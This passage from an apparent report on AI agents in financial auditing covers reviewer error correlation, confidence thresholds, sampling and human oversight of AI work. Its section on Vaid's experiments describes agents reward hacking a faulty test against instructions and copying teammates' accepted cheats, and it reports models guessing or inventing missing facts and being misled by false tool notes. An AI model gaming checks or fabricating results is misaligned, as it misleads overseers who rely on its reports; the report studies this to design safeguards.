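An experiment on software security suggests that this is plausible. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to look for security flaws in code. Some models also received notes, supposedly from an analysis tool, which falsely stated either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

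False assurances that code was safe lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because a model that read one tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The study covered 16,572 reviews across eleven model configurations. All the reviews were of code, so the size of the effect may differ in financial audits.

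In a workpaper, the equivalent of a false assurance is "date check completed, no exceptions" when the check never ran. Telling the reviewing model to be sceptical may not be enough, since the instruction that worked best in Liu and Gao's first test failed when they repeated it on new code. It worked better to check each note in a separate request and then show the reviewer which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been chance.

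A firm could apply this by giving the reviewer the contract and the delivery note, asking it for the delivery date, and only then comparing its answer with the workpaper.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of errors (20% of 20%) get past both.

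Misses are usually related, because some errors are hard for everyone. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² is the result for independent reviewers. The second term is the covariance, which measures how far the misses coincide beyond chance. A correlation of 0 means that they coincide no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5:

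0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

The second reviewer catches only 40% of the errors the first one missed, instead of the 80% it would catch if the two were independent. Together they miss 12% of errors, three times as many as independent reviewers would.

If the firm escalates every item that either reviewer flags, it will also get more false alarms than with one reviewer. If each reviewer has a false alarm rate of 10%, and their false alarms also correlate at 0.5, together they will wrongly flag 14.5% of correct items. On 980 correct items, that is about 142 false flags, compared with 98 for one reviewer.

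### How far different models' errors coincide

No published study appears to measure this correlation for misstatements. Studies from other fields show that it is substantial.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different developers. This casts some doubt on the FRC's hope that different models will have usefully different biases.

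These percentages can't go into the formula, because they describe only cases where both models are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven developers did tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 across the tests. In the main test it was 0.39, and the highest for any pair was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If two audit reviewers each missed 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.39, about 10% of errors would get past both.

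Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with a predicted 0.02% for independent models. Pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, so using models from different developers helped little. Many of the test items were ambiguous to people, which could have raised the correlation. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

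Another result suggests that firms should not let a panel of models decide by majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When only one model is right, a majority vote overrules it, whereas escalating every disagreement would send the item to a person. With 15 reviewers, people would have many items to check, so two or three reviewers are probably more practical.

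### Whether a different model is worth the trouble

Although models' errors overlap, a review by a different model can still find more errors than a second review by the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 planted errors in 30 documents and pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

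Working separately, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so both missed 65. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, slightly below Kohli's range.

The gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer instead of a different one. On the 29 items where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song's scoring program may also have scored Claude too low, because Claude often answered in English although the reference answers were in Korean.

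Which reviewer scored higher also depended on the type of material. On the ten technical tutorials, every version of the review by another model scored higher than every version by Claude, but on code a fresh Claude review scored highest. Audit workpapers are probably more like the tutorials than the code.

Larger studies give more support for using a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on maths, logic and general knowledge problems. Review by a model from another family improved results more than self-review did, and the benefit shrank as the two models became more similar. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from self-review because they already check their work while answering.

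*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar bias in questions about medical images. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a new session and without being told which model had written them. Starting a new session is therefore not enough to make a model independent of its earlier work.

The sensible choice for an audit firm is to use a strong reviewer from a different model family than the agent's and to test the two together on planted errors. The firm needs to know how many of the agent's actual errors the reviewer catches, and a reviewer tested alone could score well by catching errors that the agent never makes.

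### When agents copy a teammate's cheating

Agents on a team may also learn bad habits from each other's work, such as reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating.

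In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could see their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but catching them did not fully stop cheating from spreading. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, where agents could still see a method that worked. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 went on to cheat.

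Something similar could happen in an audit. Suppose an output schema requires a delivery date for every contract, but one delivery note is missing. An agent that correctly leaves the field empty fails the check, while one that copies the invoice date passes. If other agents can see the accepted workpaper, they may do the same when they are missing notes. Huang and colleagues observed an agent fill a gap in a workpaper instead of leaving the item open, though it had no other agent to copy.

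We can't infer from Vaid's percentages how often this would happen in audits. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if the warning came before the system accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it came afterwards. This suggests that an audit system should mark a workpaper as accepted only after a person or an automated check has compared it with the source documents.

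Starting each task with a new agent may also help. Among agents that continued to a second problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Keeping rejected workpapers out of the shared file also seems sensible, but Vaid has not tested it.

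## Confidence thresholds and escalation to a person

An audit team can't check everything its agents produce, so it needs a way to choose which outputs a person reviews. One way is to give each output a confidence score, accept those above a threshold and escalate the rest. For example, if the manufacturer's agent gives a delivery date a score of 98%, the date goes into the workpaper, but at 60% an auditor opens the delivery note.

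### Where the score comes from

The score can come from any of these sources:

- Stated certainty: the system asks the model how sure it is. In a variant called P(True), the model rereads its own answer and judges it true or false, and the score is the probability it gives to "true".
- Token probabilities: a language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. A low probability on the digits of a date suggests that other digits were nearly as likely.
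- Agreement across repeated runs: the agent reads the delivery note eight times. If seven runs give 4 January, the score is 7/8, or 87.5%.
- A separate predictor: the firm trains a small statistical model on answers that people have already marked right or wrong. If the predictor reads the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing), researchers call it a probe.

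Token probabilities take no extra compute, while eight reruns take eight times as much compute as one. A probe takes little compute, but the firm has to host the language model itself to access the activations.

The FRC's contract-review tool doesn't use a confidence number. It escalates when the model classifies a case as uncertain, so the model in effect sets the threshold. That threshold can shift for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, agents escalated far more often when the client's CFO hinted at a job. The tool's risk score can't replace a confidence number, because a model that overlooked a refund clause could assign a score that is far too low with high confidence.

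### Whether 95% means 95%

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Of all the dates an agent reads with 95% confidence, 95% should be correct. To test this, a firm takes outputs whose right answers it knows, groups them by confidence and works out each group's accuracy. These are invented results for 1,000 outputs:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Actual accuracy | Share accepted if the threshold is here | Error among the accepted |
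|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 60% | 10.0% |
| 85% | 250 | 190 | 76% | 85% | 14.1% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 95% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 100% | 18.5% |

This agent is overconfident in every group but the last. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

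Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b, and N is the total. For this agent, the ECE is 0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 6.25 percentage points.

The last two columns show the trade-off in choosing a threshold. Lowering it from 95% to 85% cuts the number of outputs people review from 400 to 150, but doubles the number of errors that get through from 60 to 120. None of these thresholds brings the error rate among accepted outputs below 10%, although a firm that took the scores at face value would expect 5%.

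The confidence score also has to rank right answers above wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. The agent got 815 of the 1,000 outputs right, so a tool that gave every output a score of 81.5% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to escalate. The standard measure of this ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

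### Weighing the error against the review

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, C the cost of an error that nobody catches, and R the cost of having a person review the output. Accepting the output costs p × C on average. Reviewing it costs R, assuming for now that the reviewer always finds the error. The firm should therefore escalate when:

p × C > R

Dividing by C gives p > R/C, so the right threshold depends on the item. Here are two hypothetical ones from the manufacturer's audit:

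| | Balance owed by a large customer | Supplier's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £2,000,000 | £2,000 |
| Agent's confidence | 97% | 85% |
| Probability of error (p) | 3% | 15% |
| Cost of an uncaught error (C) | £20,000 | £100 |
| Expected cost of accepting (p × C) | £600 | £15 |
| Cost of review (R) | £150 | £25 |
| Decision | Escalate | Accept |
| Confidence needed to accept (1 − R/C) | 99.25% | 75% |

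A single threshold of 90% would get both decisions wrong, because it would accept the balance and send the invoice to a person.

Reviewers also miss errors. If d is the reviewer's detection rate, a review prevents only p × d × C of expected cost, so the condition becomes p × d × C > R. With a detection rate of 75%, reviewing the balance is worth £450, still three times what it costs.

The rule works only if the probabilities are roughly accurate. If answers at 85% confidence are correct only 70% of the time, accepting the invoice costs £30 on average, so the firm should escalate it.

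If the team has a fixed number of review hours instead of a price for each review, it can start with the items that save the most per hour. Reviewing the balance takes two hours and saves £300 an hour, while reviewing the invoice takes 20 minutes and saves £45 an hour.

C, the cost of an error, is the hardest number to set. It can't simply be the item's amount, because later checks may catch the error and some errors matter more than others. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a wrong audit opinion. As a practical way around this, a firm could send a person every item large enough to be material by itself, whatever the agent's confidence, and apply the cost rule to the rest. It would need an exception for items that are material by nature, such as a £40,000 bribe. It should also take the amount from the ledger, since an agent that misread £900,000 as £9,000 would otherwise understate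 the cost of its own error.

### Small errors that add up

The cost rule applies to one output at a time, but the auditor also has to judge misstatements together. Suppose the manufacturer has 4,000 invoices like the one in the table, and the agent must classify each as a repair, which is an expense, or new equipment, which is an asset. If the agent is 85% confident in each classification, all 4,000 pass the rule. If it is also well calibrated, about 600 are wrong, at £2,000 each.

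The combined effect on profit depends on the direction of the errors. If they are independent and equally likely to raise or lower profit, they mostly cancel, and the net effect is typically around £49,000. If they share a cause, such as an agent that always accepts the company's label of "equipment", they all raise profit. The total is then £1.2 million, above materiality of £1 million, although no single invoice was worth a £25 review.

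A firm can guard against this by adding up p × amount for all the accepted outputs of one kind and comparing the total with materiality. If the total is too high, an auditor could review all 4,000 invoices, which would cost £100,000. Checking first how the agent tells repairs from equipment would be much cheaper, since one correction there could fix hundreds of invoices.

### How well the scores work on financial documents

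*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of confidence score on five open-weight models that can read images, using questions about charts and documents. Three of the scores came from the models' own outputs, and the other four were trained probes.

When the models rated their own answers, they gave more than 80% confidence to between 87% and 94% of their wrong answers, depending on the question set. An 80% threshold would have let those errors through.

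Khanmohammadi and colleagues also asked how many answers a firm could accept without review while keeping the error among them below a limit. The last two columns show the best result for any of the five models with any of three leading scores:

| Questions about | Average accuracy of the five models | Most that could pass at 5% error | Most that could pass at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 60.8% | 49.6% | 94.4% |
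| Mixed financial figures | 41.8% | 10.5% | 31.2% |
| Documents in English | 44.8% | 10.3% | 52.8% |
| Documents in Chinese | 34.5% | 0% | 43.7% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because each threshold was the best one for the same answers used to score it. A firm would have to set its threshold using past answers, and the threshold might work less well on new ones.

The models in the study are also much weaker than those an audit firm would probably choose. An agent that gets 96% of its answers right meets a 5% error limit without any confidence threshold. Confidence scores tended to separate right from wrong answers better where the model was more accurate, so a stronger model might also have more useful scores.

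A firm that sets its confidence threshold from a sample of checked answers mainly needs a score that ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is essential if the firm reads "80%" literally. Khanmohammadi and colleagues argue that only a calibrated score is safe to use with a threshold, but in their own results more answers passed with a poorly calibrated score. On the English documents, with one threshold for all five models, 21.1% of answers passed at 20% error using P(True), which was badly overconfident, compared with 0.6% and none using the two best-calibrated probes.

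The confidence scores were best at separating right answers from wrong ones on tasks such as reading text from an image, where the AUROC reached about 0.80. On true-or-false questions about a chart, most AUROCs were close to 0.5, which is no better than chance. This is a concern for auditing because much of the work amounts to answering true-or-false questions, such as whether a delivery note supports a recorded sale.

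In another test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues looked for answers that models gave without using the image. They replaced each chart with a random picture and picked out the cases where the first token of the answer stayed the same. On the mixed figures, only 42% of these answers were right, but the models' self-assessed confidence in them averaged 91%. A probe called BICR, whose training included comparisons between real and blank images, gave them 49%. An agent could similarly report high confidence in a date on a delivery note without having used the image of the note.

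### Errors the model repeats every time

Agreement across repeated runs, a seemingly more objective measure, cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three open-weight models questions about company filings, then reran each question eight times. On FinQA, one of the question sets also used to test FinVerify, 15% to 23% of the answers on which all eight reruns agreed were wrong, depending on the model. The most common cause was a wrong calculation with the right figures, followed by choosing a wrong figure.

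The true share may be higher for audit purposes, because Wang accepted answers up to 2% off, and errors of that size can be material.

Wang then tested how many of the errors people would see if they reviewed only the most doubtful 20% of answers. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a random 20% of answers would include 20% of the errors. Selecting answers by P(True) raised this to 37%, and selecting them with a probe raised it to 45%. The model had got about 30% of the questions wrong, so even with the probe, roughly a fifth of the unreviewed answers would still have been wrong.

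The probe also lost its advantage when Wang trained it on one set of questions and used it on another, where it usually did worse than scores that needed no training. An audit firm would probably have to train separate probes for, say, leases and revenue contracts.

Calibration also varies with task difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that 11 popular models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A single threshold would therefore send reviewers too many easy items and too few hard ones. A firm should build a separate calibration table for each type of work, especially because agents do much worse on revenue than on journal entries.

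### How often leading models guess

A system can let the model decline to answer instead of relying on a score. FinVerify, for example, abstained when it lacked evidence. Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields that include business and law. They work at the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the current version, the "hallucination rate" is:

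rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows what this means for three of them. The breakdown for Claude follows from its net score, which is the share right minus the share wrong:

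| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

A confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than the other two models, but a user who accepted its answers would also have accepted many more errors. Gemini 4 Carbon might be the better choice for an audit firm with people available to handle the questions it declines.

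Newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the share of missed questions on which OpenAI's models guessed fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and its net score of 67 implies that it also guessed on more than half of the questions it missed.

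These questions test what a model remembers, whereas an audit agent can normally read the documents. The figures are most relevant when a document is missing, because an agent that tends to guess may then invent the missing information, like the one that documented work on events after year-end without any information about them.

### Checking a sample of what passed

Raising the threshold doesn't solve confident errors. If an agent is 99% sure of a wrong date, a threshold of 98% lets the error through, and a threshold of 99.5% sends almost everything to a person. The firm can only estimate how many such errors there are by checking a sample of the outputs it accepted.

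The sample has to be random. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the firm needs a sample large enough that this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

If a reviewer checks 59 accepted outputs and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to check 299 outputs and find no errors. If the reviewer finds one error in 59, the firm can say only that the error rate is below about 7.8%. To stay below 5% with one error, it would need a sample of 93.

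Even a perfect result may not be enough for an audit. If the system accepted 2,600 of the manufacturer's contracts with an error rate just under 5%, nearly 130 could be wrong, worth about £6.5 million at an average of £50,000 each. At 1%, up to 26 contracts worth £1.3 million could be wrong, which still exceeds materiality if the whole value of each is in error.

Auditors already have a method for this, monetary unit sampling, which gives every pound the same chance of selection, so large items are more likely to be selected. To conclude that less than £1 million of £150 million is wrong, the team would need about 450 selections without an error. Large contracts could be selected more than once, so the team might have to read fewer than 450 contracts. The method is much less useful for finding amounts that are too low or missing, because an item recorded at zero has no chance of selection.

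These numbers hold only if the reviewer finds every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches 75% of errors, finding none in a sample of 59 shows only that the error rate is below about 6.6%.

Sampling unescalated outputs also keeps the calibration table accurate. If people check only the escalated outputs, the firm can measure the agent's accuracy only for outputs where its confidence was low.

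### What people do with a low score

Escalation also fails if the person who receives the output accepts it anyway. The best field evidence comes from bookkeeping, where Choi and Xie studied 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* explains that the software showed a confidence level for each transaction's classification.

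Experienced accountants tended to step in when the confidence score was low. According to Stanford GSB, junior staff were more likely to accept the output at face value, even when the system flagged it as uncertain, and they gained less from the software. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions.

The accountants in the study were doing bookkeeping rather than auditing, and they chose when to intervene. An audit firm can be stricter and block an output until somebody has opened the source document. The findings still suggest that it matters who reviews the escalated items. In most audit teams a junior is the obvious choice because juniors cost less per hour, but a low R in the cost rule isn't worth it if the reviewer's detection rate is also low.

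The FRC wants firms to test tools for overconfidence before release and to warn staff if a tool gives wrong answers in confident language, but its guidance sets no numerical threshold. EY, KPMG, Deloitte and PwC don't give one either in the agent descriptions discussed earlier, and it is unclear whether any audit firm has published its thresholds or how they perform. To judge a threshold, an outsider would need to know the share of outputs that pass it and the error rate in a random sample of those that pass.

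## Whether people find errors when they review AI work

An output that fails a rule, a second model's review or a confidence threshold usually goes to a person, and how much that helps depends on how many errors the person finds. Researchers measure this by giving people work that contains errors the researchers already know about. The main experiments tested managers, teachers and volunteers, not auditors, so the results are only a rough guide to what an audit team would find.

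### Managers missed more than half of the errors

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an audit review. The 813 participants who passed an attention check were managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources (HR). Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budget documents and HR managers got job descriptions.

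All three groups received the same drafts, and only the stated author differed. One group read that an AI tool had produced them, another that they came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" reporting to the manager, and the third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

On average, the managers found about 41% of the errors, whoever the supposed author was. About 30% of their flags marked something that wasn't an error. If an agent gets 20 of 1,000 contracts wrong, a reviewer with that detection rate would catch about 8 and miss about 12. A second reviewer with the same detection rate, whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would bring the total caught to about 13.

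Auditors might do better than the managers in the experiment because they know the client, can ask questions, and usually have more than four minutes per document. But every document the managers reviewed contained errors, and review is probably harder when most of the work is right.

The author's label did seem to matter in one group. In the survey before the experiment, 23% of managers said their company listed AI agents alongside staff on its organisation chart. The table shows detection rates for managers whose companies did and did not list agents this way. The figures in the last two columns are the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of each label.

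| Share of errors found | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No AI agents on the chart | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| AI agents on the chart | 37% | 30% | 42% |

Managers who already had AI "colleagues" found fewer errors when they believed one had written the draft. Wiles and colleagues report a 16% drop in a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that were correct. The detection rate alone fell by about a fifth, from 37% to 30%. The bottom row of the table probably covers only 50 to 60 managers per label, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Even the most successful group missed more than half of the errors.

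When Wiles and colleagues asked the same managers to divide accountability for the documents, the AI-employee label reduced the manager's share by about 9 percentage points and increased the AI system's by about 8. Requests for another reviewer rose from 50% to 72%. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin and asks why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

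People on an audit team can easily leave checking to someone else, because a manager and a partner always review the work next. A preparer who expects the manager to catch mistakes may check less, while the manager assumes the preparer has already checked.

### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

The managers had to search for errors, but the error was in plain view in an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

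The 5 was always wrong by three points. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggested grade was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. This is how far the teachers' own grades were from the right one, on average:

| | Grade supposedly from a colleague | Grade supposedly from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
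| Suggested grade too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers' final error was therefore about half to two-thirds the size of their initial error, although they only had to count the correct answers. Some teachers may have had reasons to depart from a strict count, but the pattern held when Goulas and colleagues treated grades one point higher or lower as the fair grade.

The AI label made a difference only for harsh grades, where Goulas and colleagues estimated the extra error at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and regions. The raw averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%. For lenient grades, the small difference between the labels could easily be chance.

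Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers who saw the AI as a competent grader. That explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the grader's ability after entering their own grade, and on average they rated the human grader as more able. Teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most clearly to harsh AI grades, although the differences between groups are uncertain. A firm's most enthusiastic AI users may therefore not be its best reviewers.

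Teachers left larger errors in the lenient case under both labels. That case is closer to the error an auditor most needs to catch, such as an agent writing "no exceptions" when there was one. The comparison with auditing is loose, but it gives no reason to think people are naturally strict with work that looks too favourable.

### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Neither experiment had a group that worked without a draft or a suggested grade, so they can't show whether seeing one made people do worse. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included such a group, though their task was further from auditing. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents,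 but it costs 5.

Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each time with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and decided for themselves what to submit.

| Share of puzzles solved | No AI available | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
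|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Across all three experiments, participants who consulted a chatbot with the wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. In the first experiment alone, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time, which is why accounts of the study give different numbers.

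Those percentages overstate the harm, because many participants would have chosen the same tempting answer without AI. A fairer measure is the drop of about 14 percentage points, from 45.8% with no AI to 31.5% with a wrong AI answer. That is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on a reviewer as a safeguard.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", when people adopt the AI's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored well on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

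The second experiment limited half of the participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). But across all three experiments, people under time pressure replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without it. An auditor close to a filing deadline might likewise suspect an error but lack the time to identify it.

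In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also solved fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong (45.5%) than with the same incentives and no chatbot (64.2%).

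### Reviewers don't know what they missed

In these experiments, reviewers mostly couldn't tell when their reviews were weak. If they could, they would be able to spend longer on a weak review or ask for help, and it would do less damage.

Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence from 65% to 77% in the first puzzle experiment, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers.

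Wiles and colleagues tested more directly whether managers knew how well they had reviewed, by asking if they wanted someone else to review the documents too. When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone said yes. In a second version, managers who asked for another review gained three prize tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had found more. Fewer than half asked under these terms, although the average manager had found only 41% of the errors. In the AI-tool group, the decision matched the manager's actual performance 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

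A junior who has missed seven errors out of ten may believe that the workpaper is clean. This weakens any system in which juniors decide what to escalate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap among 36 people overseeing AI agents. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, which produce no visible failure. The participants tested the work and looked through the results, but they never ran the check that could have revealed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread what they found. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their detection of defects varied a lot. A log that shows an auditor opening files and running checks is therefore weak evidence of a good review.

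High agreement between a reviewer and an agent is also hard to interpret. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with help from agents that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. "Auditing" here means testing an AI system, not examining financial statements. The participants often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. They may have been careless, or the agents may have been right, and only an independent answer key could show which. The same applies to an audit firm whose staff accept nearly everything an agent writes.

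### Why people miss the errors

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer goes through 50 items on average for each error and comes to expect correct work. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people make less effort as the AI improves. In Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, which Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, those with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and blindly followed its recommendations, while those with a worse one stayed more alert and critical.

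Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. In those experiments, the chatbot was wrong about half the time and the suggested grade was wrong every time, whereas the best agents satisfy about 96% of the grading points on audit workpapers. An auditor who sees one error a week has much less reason to stay suspicious.

Fluent writing probably adds to the problem. People often take hesitation or clumsy wording as a sign that a colleague is unsure, but a language model can write an invented conclusion as smoothly as a correct one. Shaw and Nave believe that fluent, confident answers make people less vigilant. Their experiments didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so this remains an interpretation.

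A finished answer also acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. The teachers' grades fit this pattern, since many moved from 5 towards the right grade but stopped short. An auditor who reads "allowance: £1.4 million, reasonable" may likewise ask whether £1.4 million is defensible, when the better question is what the allowance should be.

People also miss errors because they take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. The newsletter Less Clicks reports a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of critical events when the aid failed to flag them, while people without an aid missed 3%. The aid was far simpler than a language model, but the same danger applies to any audit system that shows people only the unresolved items, because reviewers don't expect errors in a contract the agent has marked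 as resolved.

Finally, checking feels like wasted effort when it almost never changes anything. An economic model shows why it may actually be wasted effort for a reviewer who cares mainly about pay and time.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive as AI improves

The pay needed to keep people checking an AI's work rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out the mathematics and extends it.

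A simplified version uses four quantities: p is the probability that the agent's output is wrong, d is the reviewer's detection rate after a proper check, k is the effort that check requires of the reviewer, and W is the amount the firm pays for each item that turns out to be right. The firm pays this way because it can't observe effort.

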